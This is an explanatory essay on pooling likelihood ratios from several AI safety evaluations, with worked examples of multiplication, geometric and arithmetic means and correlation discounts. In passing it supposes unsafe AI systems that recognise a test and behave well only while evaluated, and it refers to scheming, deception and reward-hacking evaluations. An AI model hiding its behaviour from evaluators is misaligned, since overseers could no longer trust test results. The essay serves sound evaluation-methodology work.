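# Combining likelihood ratios from several safety evaluations: product, geometric mean and arithmetic mean

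## What one evaluation's likelihood ratio says, and three ways to combine several

A safety evaluation is a test for harmful behaviour in an AI system. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts with a judge that scores each answer as harmful or harmless. Others are red-teaming campaigns, in which people or programs attack the system and adapt to its replies. Developers usually run several evaluations before a release, and somebody then has to combine the results into one judgement about whether the system is safe. Probability theory puts the results on a common scale, the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe. There are at least three plausible ways to combine several likelihood ratios into one: multiply them, take their geometric mean or take their arithmetic mean. On the same evidence, the combined ratios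 can differ by a factor of twenty.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

"Safe" and "unsafe" need definitions before anyone can assign them probabilities. One workable approach is to pick a category of harm, such as help with cyberattacks, and compare the hypothesis that the system produces it at an unacceptable rate (unsafe) with the hypothesis that it does so at an acceptable rate (safe). A safe system in this sense can still misbehave, and in the benchmark examples below it does so half as often as an unsafe one.

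The odds are the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. A reviewer who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the system is unsafe has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a result, written Λ, is the probability of that result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. Bayes' rule then takes a very short form:

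odds after the result = Λ × odds before the result

This follows from dividing Bayes' rule for "unsafe" by Bayes' rule for "safe". The overall probability of the result appears in both, so it cancels. Steinhardt's (2022) university lecture *Bayesian Aggregation of Evidence* presents the resulting form as more convenient for yes/no questions.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio below 1 is evidence for safety, and a ratio above 1 is evidence against it. The logarithm of Λ is called the weight of evidence and is measured in bits when the base is 2, so a ratio of 0.5 has a weight of −1 bit and a ratio of 0.25 has a weight of −2 bits. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes long chains of evidence easier to follow.

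A likelihood ratio is different from odds, though people confuse the two. *Notes on the UK Non-Native Organism Risk Assessment Scheme* (2008) identifies this mistake in the user manual of a British scheme for judging whether a species will become invasive. The manual treated the ratio as the odds of seeing a given score in an invasive species. That would be right only if the probabilities of the score in invasive and non-invasive species added up to 1, and there is no reason why they should.

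### What a clean result is worth

An evaluation has a clean result when no harmful behaviour appears. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research group of a security company, APIsec Research Labs, calculates how much a clean result should change the odds. Readers can check the mathematics, which Kaur calls elementary, with a calculator, so they don't have to rely much on the paper's authority.

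Suppose one trial of an evaluation elicits harm from an unsafe system with probability q1 and from a safe system with probability q0. The unsafe system gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − q1, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − q1)^n. The same goes for the safe system with q0 in place of q1. Dividing gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

Λ = [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

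Suppose an evaluation uses 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and the unsafe system gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand, while the safe system does so for one in two thousand. The unsafe system then has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers, and the safe system has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. For the reviewer who started at 20%, 520 clean answers therefore lower the probability that the system is unsafe only to about 16%.

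If the harm is ten times as common, with rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the unsafe system passes only about 0.5% of the time and the safe one about 7%. Λ then falls to about 0.07, and the reviewer's probability that the system is unsafe drops from 20% to just under 2%. The number of prompts and the clean result are the same as before, but the expected number of harmful answers is higher. When the rates are small, Λ is close to e^(−d), where d is the expected number of harmful answers from the unsafe system minus the expected number from the safe one. In the first case d is 0.52 − 0.26 = 0.26, and in the second it is 5.2 − 2.6 = 2.6. A clean result is therefore much stronger evidence of safety when an unsafe system would probably have given several harmful answers than when it would probably have passed anyway.

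By the same reasoning, one harmful output in n trials has the likelihood ratio (q1/q0) × [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^(n−1). With 520 prompts and the lower pair of rates, the ratio is 1.54, which is mild evidence that the system is unsafe. With the higher pair, it is about 0.15, so a single failure is evidence that the system is safe, because an unsafe system would be expected to fail about five times.

The formula is also used outside AI testing. *Split the Labor* (2026), which deals with pooling the outputs of several sources, uses the same expression for a source that could have named an answer but did not. If the source would often have named the answer, the method treats the omission as evidence against that answer instead of ignoring it.

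### Why a high elicitation rate alone proves nothing

Calculating Λ requires knowing how often an attack succeeds against an unsafe system and how often it succeeds against a safe one. Red teams like to report a single success rate, but a high one doesn't by itself show that a test is searching. Kaur describes an adaptive campaign that breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If that campaign fails, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, from a single trial. A passive benchmark with rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to reach the same Λ.

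If the campaign also breaks safe systems 85% of the time, one failure gives Λ = 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67. Five independent failures together then carry less evidence than the single failure above. If the campaign breaks safe systems 90% of the time, Λ is exactly 1, and a failure carries no information about which kind of system the red team faced. The red team is equally skilled in all three cases, as measured by q1.

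Both rates are hard to measure. Measuring q1 takes a positive control, meaning a reference model known to be capable of the harm. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate at which their procedures catch them. The measured q1 may also be too high, because a system that recognises an evaluation and behaves well for its duration is harder to catch than the reference model. A clean result is then weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies. Measuring q0 is harder still, since it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. If nothing better is available, an upper bound on q0 will do, because it pushes Λ towards 1 and so errs on the side of caution.

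### Repeating one evaluation and running different ones

The exponent n in the formula already combines many results by multiplication. Conditional independence allows this. Two results are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the system is safe or unsafe, knowing the first doesn't help us predict the second. Then P(both results if unsafe) equals P(first if unsafe) × P(second if unsafe), and the same holds for "safe". Dividing one equation by the other gives a joint likelihood ratio of Λ1 × Λ2. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, state the condition for both safe and unsafe systems, and *Split the Labor* proves the equivalent rule for logarithms, where the weights add.

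Without conditional independence, Bayes' rule still holds, but the second factor becomes the probability of the second result given the first result and an unsafe system, divided by its probability given the first result and a safe system. This ratio is rarely recorded.

The condition fails when something makes results agree within the group of unsafe systems, or within the group of safe ones. Agreement across both groups together is harmless if it arises only because good evaluations respond to whether a system is safe. Steinhardt's lecture opens with a friend who has a headache but no fever, no cough and a negative Covid test. Among people who do have Covid, those without a fever are presumably more likely to lack a cough too, since some cases are mild. Multiplying a ratio for "no fever" by a ratio for "no cough" would therefore overstate the evidence that the friend is healthy. The same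 problem arises in AI when an unsafe system detects testing and adopts one policy of good behaviour throughout. Kaur points out that such a policy is a bottleneck that limits the total information any number of evaluations can supply.

It helps here to separate running one evaluation again from running a different one. A repeat belongs inside the formula. Language models produce partly random outputs, so fresh trials carry fresh information, and n goes up. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, has developed a statistical framework called HiBayES with this randomness in mind, and Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Evaluation of Blackbox LLM Behavior*, apply Bayesian methods to refusal rates on a single benchmark. But the repeat has to be a real one. On Kaur's account an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in the light of the last reply, has run one trial and not a hundred.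 A second trial means starting over with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried across. (Prompts written from a common template are also less than fully independent, which lowers the effective n.)

Repeating an evaluation cannot correct a wrong value of q1. If a system hides its behaviour on the first run of a benchmark, it will probably hide it on the tenth too, and the larger n only makes the mistaken ratio more extreme. Running different evaluations in parallel offers some protection, because each has its own q1 and q0 and may fail for different reasons. Each evaluation also yields its own Λ, and these ratios then need to be combined.

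Separate evaluations can be very similar. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, which claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the eleven tasks testing the model's awareness of its own situation were variations on one pattern, in which the model had to realise that it could not finish a job without editing a configuration file. The reviewers declined to count the eleven tasks as independent evidence.

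### Three totals from the same results

Suppose three different evaluations of one system, all bearing on the same pair of hypotheses, give likelihood ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6. The first two favour safety, and the third counts mildly against it. Ratios of this size are not unusual. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, a clean result on 458 prompts gives about 0.1, and a clean result on 320 prompts gives about 0.2. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, one harmful output in 447 prompts gives about 1.6. The last column of the table starts from the reviewer's 20%.

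| Rule | Calculation | Pooled likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.1 × 0.2 × 1.6 | 0.032 | 0.8% |
| Geometric mean | cube root of 0.032 | 0.317 | 7.4% |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1 + 0.2 + 1.6)/3 | 0.633 | 13.7% |

The three results have weights of about −3.3, −2.3 and +0.7 bits. The product adds these weights, and the geometric mean averages them. The arithmetic mean averages the ratios themselves, so the largest one dominates. Here, the single unfavourable result contributes 1.6 of the 1.9 in the sum. The arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, and equals it only when all the ratios are equal. Since low values favour safety, the arithmetic mean is always at least as cautious as the geometric mean.

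None of the three is obviously right. The product gives every result its full weight, which seems excessive if the second evaluation largely repeats the first. The means can make a system look less safe after a second favourable result. The first evaluation alone gives a ratio of 0.1, and adding the second, which also favours safety, raises it to 0.14 with the geometric mean or 0.15 with the arithmetic mean. What would have to be true of the evaluations for each combined ratio to be correct? And how often would the choice of method change the verdict, given a decision threshold τ that depends on the consequences of being wrong?

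The literature on AI evaluation has not settled how to combine likelihood ratios. Kaur works out the weight of a single source and explicitly leaves open how to combine the weights of different kinds of evidence. Five searches, three of preprints and two of the wider web, found no published work comparing the geometric and arithmetic means for safety evaluations, but so few searches could have missed one.

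The closest work addresses other questions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of AI agents, combines confidence scores with a weighted geometric mean because one very weak score lowers it more than it would lower an arithmetic mean. The paper adds that this does not solve the problem of dependence. Its reason for preferring the geometric mean also reverses for likelihood ratios, because a low ratio is good news and the geometric mean is therefore more lenient than the arithmetic mean.

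In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) multiply the probabilities that the separate parts of an argument hold, rather than likelihood ratios. If each of seven parts has a 99.3% probability of holding, confidence in the whole argument is about 95%. Each added part lowers confidence because all the parts have to be true, whereas under the product rule each added likelihood ratio below 1 raises it.

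The external reviewers of the DeepMind case considered likelihood ratios but published verbal grades such as "weak confirmation" instead. They wrote that the evidence overlapped and that the probabilities would have been highly subjective. They also thought the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment. This is a fair warning against false precision, but a reader with several verbal grades still has to combine them somehow.

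Tammet and colleagues study the problem in general probability theory rather than safety testing in particular. If two sources report probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 on the same yes/no question, averaging gives 0.55, geometric pooling gives 0.57 and multiplying the odds gives 0.63. According to their analysis, each figure is exactly right under a particular assumption about how the two reports were produced.

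## Independent and duplicated evaluations: when to multiply and when to take the geometric mean

Multiplying likelihood ratios is right when the evaluations are conditionally independent, and taking their geometric mean is right when the evaluations all duplicate the same result. Most real collections of evaluations fall between these cases, but both cases have exact answers and show what goes wrong when a reviewer mistakes one for the other.

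### Independent results multiply

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, gives a simple example. Someone draws a ball from one of two boxes without knowing which box it is. A white ball is 13 times as probable from the first box as from the second, so drawing one multiplies the odds on the first box by 13. The person puts the ball back, shakes the box and draws white again. This multiplies the updated odds by another 13, so the two draws together multiply the original odds by 169.

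The second factor is 13 only because of the putting back and shaking, which stop the first draw from affecting the second, whichever box it is. The same argument extends to any number of independent results:

pooled Λ = Λ1 × Λ2 × … × Λn

Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, credits the philosopher Charles Peirce with noticing in 1878 that the logarithms of likelihood ratios add, and says Turing discovered this independently.

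The definition in *The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) requires the results to be independent among safe systems and also among unsafe ones. Suppose each of two evaluations comes out clean for 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Safe systems fail at random, and their two results are independent. But the unsafe systems that pass are the ones that recognise a test, and they pass both times. Two clean results then have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the system is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe. The true joint ratio is 0.2/0.64, or about 0.31, whereas the product is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

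The joint ratio of 0.31 is higher than the 0.25 from the first evaluation alone, so the second clean result is mild evidence that the system is unsafe. This is because a safe system would have failed the second evaluation a fifth of the time, while an unsafe system that had already recognised the first test would always have passed the second.

Dependence among safe systems alone has the opposite effect. If the safe systems that pass one evaluation always pass the other, while unsafe systems' results are independent, the joint ratio is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, and the product is slightly too cautious. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) gives a stronger example from legal evidence, in which an eyewitness tells a story that would clear the defendant but is odd enough to sound invented. If a second, independent witness tells a similar odd story, their combined weight can exceed the sum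 of their separate weights, because two liars would be unlikely to invent the same thing. A reviewer who suspects dependence therefore can't assume that the product errs in a particular direction.

### Why a mean misses the second result

Kaur's earlier example of a discriminating red-team campaign shows how quickly independent evidence builds up. One campaign that fails to break the system gives a ratio of 1/9, two give 1/81 and three give 1/729. A reviewer who starts with a 20% chance that the system is unsafe goes down to 2.7%, then 0.3%, then 0.03%. Kaur calculates that if the combined ratio must fall below 0.1, one campaign just misses the threshold and two are enough. The geometric and arithmetic means of the ratios both stay at 1/9, however many campaigns fail to break the system.

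Any mean of several likelihood ratios lies between the smallest and the largest of them, so it can never be more reassuring than the most reassuring single result.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, make the corresponding argument about people's opinions. They call it "synergy" when people who already agree should become more confident on hearing each other than any of them was before. They admit that this can look like a defect at first. But suppose two people both started at 50% and each moved to 80% on separate evidence. Each person's evidence multiplied the odds by 4, so the two together multiply them by 16, which gives 94%. Averaging the two opinions gives 80%, the same as one person's evidence alone.

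For independent results, the geometric mean measures something else:

log(geometric mean) = (log Λ1 + log Λ2 + … + log Λn)/n

The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average weight of evidence per evaluation. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) both interpret a logarithmic pool as the opinion of an imaginary expert who received evidence of average strength. The 2024 work then raises the objection that adding the experts' evidence seems more appropriate than averaging it, which is correct if the evidence is independent.

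In the earlier example with ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, the total weight is about −5.0 bits and the average is about −1.7 bits, which corresponds to the geometric mean of 0.317. If three more independent evaluations give the same three ratios, the product falls from 0.032 to 0.001, but the geometric mean stays at 0.317. The geometric mean is therefore a reasonable way to compare how informative two suites of evaluations are per test. The pooled ratio for n independent results is the geometric mean raised to the power n, which equals the product.

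Geometric pooling of independent evidence loses nothing in one unusual case. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, discuss a result by Baccelli and Stewart about two people who start from shared beliefs and toss the same coin separately. Each then announces a probability for every possible complete sequence of tosses. Geometric pooling of these probabilities gives exactly what someone who had seen all the tosses would believe, because each person assigns zero to every sequence that contradicts what they saw, and the geometric mean of zero and any other number is zero. Pettigrew and Weisberg are not very impressed by this result, because the harmonic mean does the same, and because people who share a probability for every sequence have in effect shared their evidence and could more easily say what they saw. A likelihood ratio for "safe" against "unsafe" contains far less detail,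 so geometric pooling of independent ratios does lose information.

### Several reports of one result

Now suppose that a system card, a press release and a regulator's summary all give the likelihood ratio of the same benchmark run. Once the first report is in, the other two are certain to say the same thing whether the system is safe or unsafe, so each has a ratio of 1. The joint ratio is just Λ. Multiplying gives Λ³. If Λ is 0.1, the reviewer who starts at 20% should end at 2.4%, and multiplying takes the probability down to 0.025%, a hundred times too low. The geometric mean gives the right answer for any number of copies:

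(Λ × Λ × … × Λ)^(1/n) = (Λ^n)^(1/n) = Λ

The discount exponent α should be 1 for independent results and 1/n for n copies of the same result. Tammet and colleagues simulated the second case with two sources reporting on the same observation and found no loss at α = 1/2. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) treats the two cases as the ends of a range, in which the right rule moves from multiplication towards the geometric pool as the sources share more of their observations.

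If three evaluations are exact copies, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the geometric and arithmetic means are both 0.1, so exact copying alone is no reason to prefer the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean.

When only some reports are duplicates, the reviewer should take the geometric mean within each group of duplicates and then multiply across the groups. Suppose three reports give likelihood ratios of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, where the first two describe the same run and the third describes an independent evaluation. The correct combined ratio is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Multiplying all three gives 0.002, and the geometric mean of all three is 0.126, which is less reassuring than the first run alone.

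Sorting reports into groups can be hard. Easwaran and colleagues describe two professional chicken sexers looking at the same chick. One is 70% sure that it is male and the other is 90% sure. Both have the same view of the chick, but they may be responding to different cues, and neither can say which, so it is unclear whether they have the same evidence. Two AI judges that grade the same transcripts raise a similar difficulty, because they may or may not make the same mistakes.

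The geometric mean has a clearer advantage when several analysts estimate the likelihood ratio of one result and disagree. They have the same data, but each has to estimate how often an unsafe system and a safe one would produce it. Suppose each analyst's estimate is the true ratio multiplied by a random error, and errors of "twice too high" and "twice too low" are equally common. On the log scale this becomes

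log(estimate) = log Λ + error

with errors that are symmetric around zero. Averaging the logarithms cancels the errors, and if they are independent with standard deviation σ, the error in the average has standard deviation σ/√n. Converting back from logarithms gives the geometric mean of the estimates.

If the true ratio is 0.1 and two analysts estimate it as 0.05 and 0.2, the geometric mean is exactly 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.125 and the product is 0.01. Adding more analysts doesn't remove the arithmetic mean's bias. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two, the arithmetic mean of a very large number of estimates is about 0.127. The arithmetic mean also depends on the direction in which the analysts report the ratio. If they had reported how strongly the result favours safety, their estimates would have been 20 and 5,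 with an arithmetic mean of 12.5, which is equivalent to 0.08 in the original direction. The geometric mean would have been 10, which is still equivalent to 0.1.

Symmetric errors on the log scale are an assumption, though a natural one for a quantity that can't go below zero. The errors also have to be independent. If all the analysts overestimate how often the benchmark catches an unsafe system, the mean of their estimates will too, however many analysts there are. Easwaran and colleagues hold that the correct procedure, where feasible, is to treat the analysts' reports as evidence and judge how probable they would be under each hypothesis. That takes more information about the analysts than most reviewers have, so reviewers often have to use a shortcut.

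### Twelve failures in 20 tasks and eighteen in 20

So far each evaluation has supplied a single ratio. The difference between adding and averaging evidence is easier to see with the data behind the ratios. Tammet and colleagues, following Pettigrew and Weisberg, consider a model that fails tasks of some kind at an unknown rate θ. In one run it fails 12 tasks out of 20, and in another it fails 18 out of 20. Two evaluators, one for each run, start out thinking that every failure rate is equally plausible. After their runs, their beliefs about θ are proportional to

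θ^12 (1 − θ)^8 and θ^18 (1 − θ)^2

Multiplying the two adds the exponents and gives θ^30 (1 − θ)^10, which is what an evaluator would believe after seeing 30 failures in 40 tasks. The geometric pool takes the square root of this, which halves the exponents and gives θ^15 (1 − θ)^5, the belief after 15 failures in 20 tasks. Both beliefs peak at a failure rate of 75%, but the second is less certain, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with 7 for the first.

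Pettigrew and Weisberg prove more generally that if one person sees k failures in m trials and another sees l failures in n trials, pooling their beliefs with exponent α gives the belief someone would have after α(k + l) failures in α(m + n) trials. The result holds for runs of different sizes and for more than two kinds of outcome, so it would also cover a test that sorts answers into refusals, partial help and full help.

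Likelihood ratios behave the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that "unsafe" means a failure rate of 80% and "safe" means 60%, though both rates are far too high for most real harms.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| First run, 12 failures in 20 | 0.12 |
| Second run, 18 failures in 20 | 44 |
| Product, the same as 30 in 40 | 5.5 |
| Geometric mean, the same as 15 in 20 | 2.3 |
| Arithmetic mean | 22 |

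If the two runs used different tasks, drawn separately from the same population, there really are 40 results and the evaluators should multiply. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes multiplication in this setting as adding the other person's evidence to one's own. The geometric mean would throw away half the sample. (A gap as wide as 12 against 18 is unusual when both runs measure the same failure rate, so a careful reviewer would first check that the tasks were comparable.)

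If both runs used the same 20 tasks, multiplying counts them as 40. The second run gives some information about how erratic the model is on those tasks, but little about untried tasks. Fifteen in 20 is then the better summary, but it is approximate because the two runs must disagree on at least six tasks, and a full analysis would have to model why. When the overlap between the task sets is unknown, Tammet and colleagues recommend the averaged sample because it avoids double counting.

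The arithmetic mean fits neither case. It gives a ratio of 22, four times the product, because the second run's much larger ratio dominates the average. Pettigrew and Weisberg show the same weakness with 100 coin tosses that produce 70 heads and another 100 that produce 30. The arithmetic average of the two resulting beliefs has one peak near 70% and another near 30%. But the 200 tosses together produce 100 heads, which suggests a probability of about 50%, where the geometric pool has its single peak.

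When evaluators pool their opinions repeatedly, they can turn independent evidence into duplicated evidence without noticing. In another of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, two people each toss a coin once, pool their opinions, toss again and pool again. One gets heads and then tails, and the other gets tails twice, which makes one head in four tosses. If they multiply both times, they count the first two tosses twice and end up with the opinion that two heads in six tosses would justify. If they take the geometric mean both times, they keep the correct proportion of one in four but behave as though they had seen only two tosses. Two red teams that compare conclusions every week would face the same choice, unless they kept a record of the raw results and pooled those once.

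### How much the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues measured the cost of a mismatched rule by simulating 100,000 rounds of a yes/no question. In each round the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Two sources each receive a signal that points to the right answer with a known probability between 55% and 95%, and each reports the probability of "yes" that its signal justifies. The signals are conditionally independent. Because the starting odds are 1, each source's reported odds are the same as its likelihood ratio. (With any other starting odds, the shared prior would first have to come out of the reports.)

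In a second simulation, both sources double their log-odds, so a source whose evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1 reports 16 to 1. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a standard correction, temperature scaling, divides their log-odds by a constant.

The score comes from an imaginary bettor who bets at even odds, dividing all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled probability. One bit of growth means the money doubles. The loss is how many fewer bits per round this bettor gains than one who knows the correct probability but not the answer.

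| Rule | Loss with independent evidence | Loss with doubled log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the odds | 0 | 0.118 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.070 | 0 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.089 | 0.015 |
| Always say 50% | 0.415 | 0.382 |

If the evaluations are independent, a bettor who takes the geometric mean loses about a sixth of the available growth. Multiplying duplicated evaluations doubles the log-odds, and a bettor who does this loses nearly a third. These losses compound, so after 100 rounds the bettor who wrongly uses the geometric mean has 1/128 of the money of a bettor who uses the correct probabilities, and the one who wrongly multiplies has about 1/3,600.

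The zeros in the table follow from algebra, and the simulation only confirms them. The sizes of the other losses depend on how reliable the signals are, so they wouldn't carry over to a particular set of safety evaluations. Tammet and colleagues did not test the arithmetic mean of likelihood ratios. Their last averaging rule averages probabilities, which generally gives a different answer, so its results can't be used in place of that test.

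The geometric mean succeeded in the second simulation partly by coincidence. For an evaluator, the equivalent of doubling the log-odds is reporting a likelihood ratio of 0.01 for a result that deserves 0.1. If two independent evaluators do this, the correct pooled ratio is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is also the geometric mean of their reports. With three such evaluators, the correct ratio is 0.001, but the geometric mean is still 0.01. When evaluators exaggerate by a factor of k on the log scale, raising the product of their reports to the power 1/k corrects the exaggeration, however many evaluators there are. The geometric mean uses the power 1/n, where n is the number of evaluators, so it makes the right correction only when k = n.

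The same arithmetic explains a finding about groups. The philosopher Igor Douven simulated communities of agents who try to learn the bias of a coin by tossing it privately and then pooling their opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg ran a version with 50 agents and 500 cycles of tossing and geometric pooling. The most accurate communities were those whose members overreacted to their own tosses, giving extra credit to whichever hypothesis fitted best. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that geometric pooling among 50 agents shrinks each agent's sample to a fiftieth of its size, and that overreacting makes up for some of the loss. In groups of five, where pooling discards less, the agents did best without overreacting. For the group of 50, Pettigrew and Weisberg propose that each agent count every toss 50 times before pooling, which gives exactly the same result as adding up everyone's evidence. Safety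 evaluators with independent results can combine all their evidence more simply by reporting accurate ratios and multiplying them.

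## Partly overlapping evaluations: how much to discount

Two evaluations can use different prompts and still share a grader, a method of attack or a mistaken assumption about how the system works. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) warns that reusing the same data or models can make evidence look independent when it is not. When evaluations overlap, the second result repeats part of the first but also adds new evidence, so neither the product nor the geometric mean is right. If a single correlation describes the overlap, a short formula gives a discount exponent α between those for the product and the geometric mean.

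### A discount exponent from one correlation

Suppose each of n evaluations produces a numerical score, and higher scores are worse. Scores are normally distributed, with mean μ1 for unsafe systems, mean μ0 for safe ones, and standard deviation σ in both groups. These values are the same for every evaluation, so all n are equally informative. Scores on any two evaluations have the same correlation ρ within each group. Since all systems in a group have the same safety status, ρ measures shared error. If ρ is high, a safe system that happens to do badly on one evaluation will probably do badly on the others too.

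Dividing the two bell curves at a score x and taking the logarithm gives the weight of evidence from one evaluation:

log Λ = (μ1 − μ0)(x − m)/σ²

Here m is the midpoint between the two means. The weights from all n evaluations add up to the logarithm of the product, n(μ1 − μ0)(x̄ − m)/σ², where x̄ is the average score.

The average score contains everything that the n scores can tell us about safety. The differences between the scores have the same distribution in safe and unsafe systems, and they are independent of the average, so they add nothing. The average has the same two means as a single score, but its variance is

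σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

With no correlation this is σ²/n, the usual reward for averaging. With perfect correlation it is σ², and averaging achieves nothing. Putting this variance into the formula for one score, in place of σ², gives the correct pooled likelihood ratio:

log pooled Λ = (log Λ1 + log Λ2 + … + log Λn)/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The discount exponent is therefore α = 1/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. It equals 1 when ρ is 0, which gives the product, and 1/n when ρ is 1, which gives the geometric mean.

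The table applies the formula to the earlier ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, again for a reviewer who starts at 20%. Those ratios came from counts of harmful answers, not normally distributed scores, so the table is only an illustration.

| Correlation ρ | Exponent α | Pooled likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.057 | 1.4% |
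| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 7.4% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the pooled ratio, and the effect grows with the number of evaluations. With correlation ρ, n evaluations are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. The limit is ten independent evaluations at ρ = 0.1 and two at ρ = 0.5, however large n is.

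Correlation can also make a result that disagrees with the others count for more. At ρ = 0.5, the two favourable ratios of 0.1 and 0.2 pool to 0.074, which is more reassuring than either alone. The third result would multiply the odds by only 1.6 on its own, but here it raises the pooled ratio from 0.074 to 0.18, a factor of 2.4. Two good scores are partly a sign that the shared error is making the system look safer than it is. That error should have improved the third score too, so an unfavourable third score is a worse sign than it would be on its own.

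The discount depends strongly on the assumption that the evaluations are equally informative. Suppose two evaluations have a correlation of 0.5, and the second separates safe from unsafe systems by twice as many standard deviations as the first. The same algebra gives the stronger evaluation an exponent of 1 and the weaker one an exponent of 0, so the reviewer should ignore the weaker result. If the stronger evaluation's separation is more than twice the weaker one's, the weaker one gets a negative exponent, because it is then mainly useful for measuring the error the two share. If ρ differs between safe and unsafe systems, no exponent is exactly right, because the spread of the scores is also evidence.

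### Prompts built from the same template

For m related observations within one sample, statisticians call 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect. Benchmark designers often write a few dozen templates and fill each of them in many ways, so a system that refuses one version of a template will tend to refuse the others. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur calculates that with ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. With 25 prompts per template it is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 0.29 times the number of prompts.

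Suppose a benchmark has 500 prompts made from 20 templates, and the harm rates are the same as before, 0.01 for an unsafe system and 0.005 for a safe one. If the prompts were independent, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.08, and the reviewer's probability that the system is unsafe would fall from 20% to 2%. With an effective sample of 147 prompts, the ratio is 0.48, and the probability falls only to about 11%.

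Kaur describes this substitution as a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template's harm rate varies randomly around the overall rate. For the same benchmark this model gives a ratio of 0.29, equivalent to about 246 independent prompts, so the substitution was too cautious here. The design effect corrects the variance of the number of harmful answers, whereas a clean result depends only on the probability of getting none. The unsafe system still passes 500 templated prompts 8.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for 500 independent ones, which makes false certification twelve or thirteen times as likely.

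Published results seldom allow either correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. It does mention that about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were affected, so responses to the same prompt were clearly correlated. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found none that reported the dependence needed to interpret its harm rates.

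Correcting for templates adjusts the likelihood ratio of one evaluation but doesn't account for a grader shared with another, so a reviewer needs two corrections, each with its own value of ρ. Suppose two benchmarks like the one above both come out clean, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Correcting for templates gives a likelihood ratio of 0.29 for each. Raising their product to the power 0.67, the exponent for two evaluations, gives a pooled ratio of 0.19. The pooled ratio would be 0.08 with only the template correction, 0.03 with only the correction between benchmarks, and 0.006 with neither.

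### Why correlation across models is a different quantity

The obvious place to look for ρ is the scores of models that have taken the same evaluations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, sycophancy and other failings. They measured how similarly each pair of evaluations ranked the models, and the average rank correlation was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the result is unlikely to be chance.

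Pairs of evaluations vary widely around the average. Two evaluations of whether a model notices that it lacks information correlated strongly, as did two evaluations of sycophancy. Two evaluations of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not, so a reviewer could not safely guess the overlap from the names.

The formula needs the correlation among systems with the same safety status. The study measured the correlation of 0.107 across all the models together, so it would be a mistake to put that figure into the formula and conclude that the 33 evaluations are worth about 7.5 independent ones.

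Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of the models are safe and half are unsafe, the two groups' average scores are two within-group standard deviations apart on every evaluation, and the errors are independent. Across all the models, any two evaluations have a correlation of 0.5 because both detect unsafe models. Within each group the correlation is 0, so the product is exactly right, and a reviewer who used 0.5 would discount the evaluations when no discount is needed.

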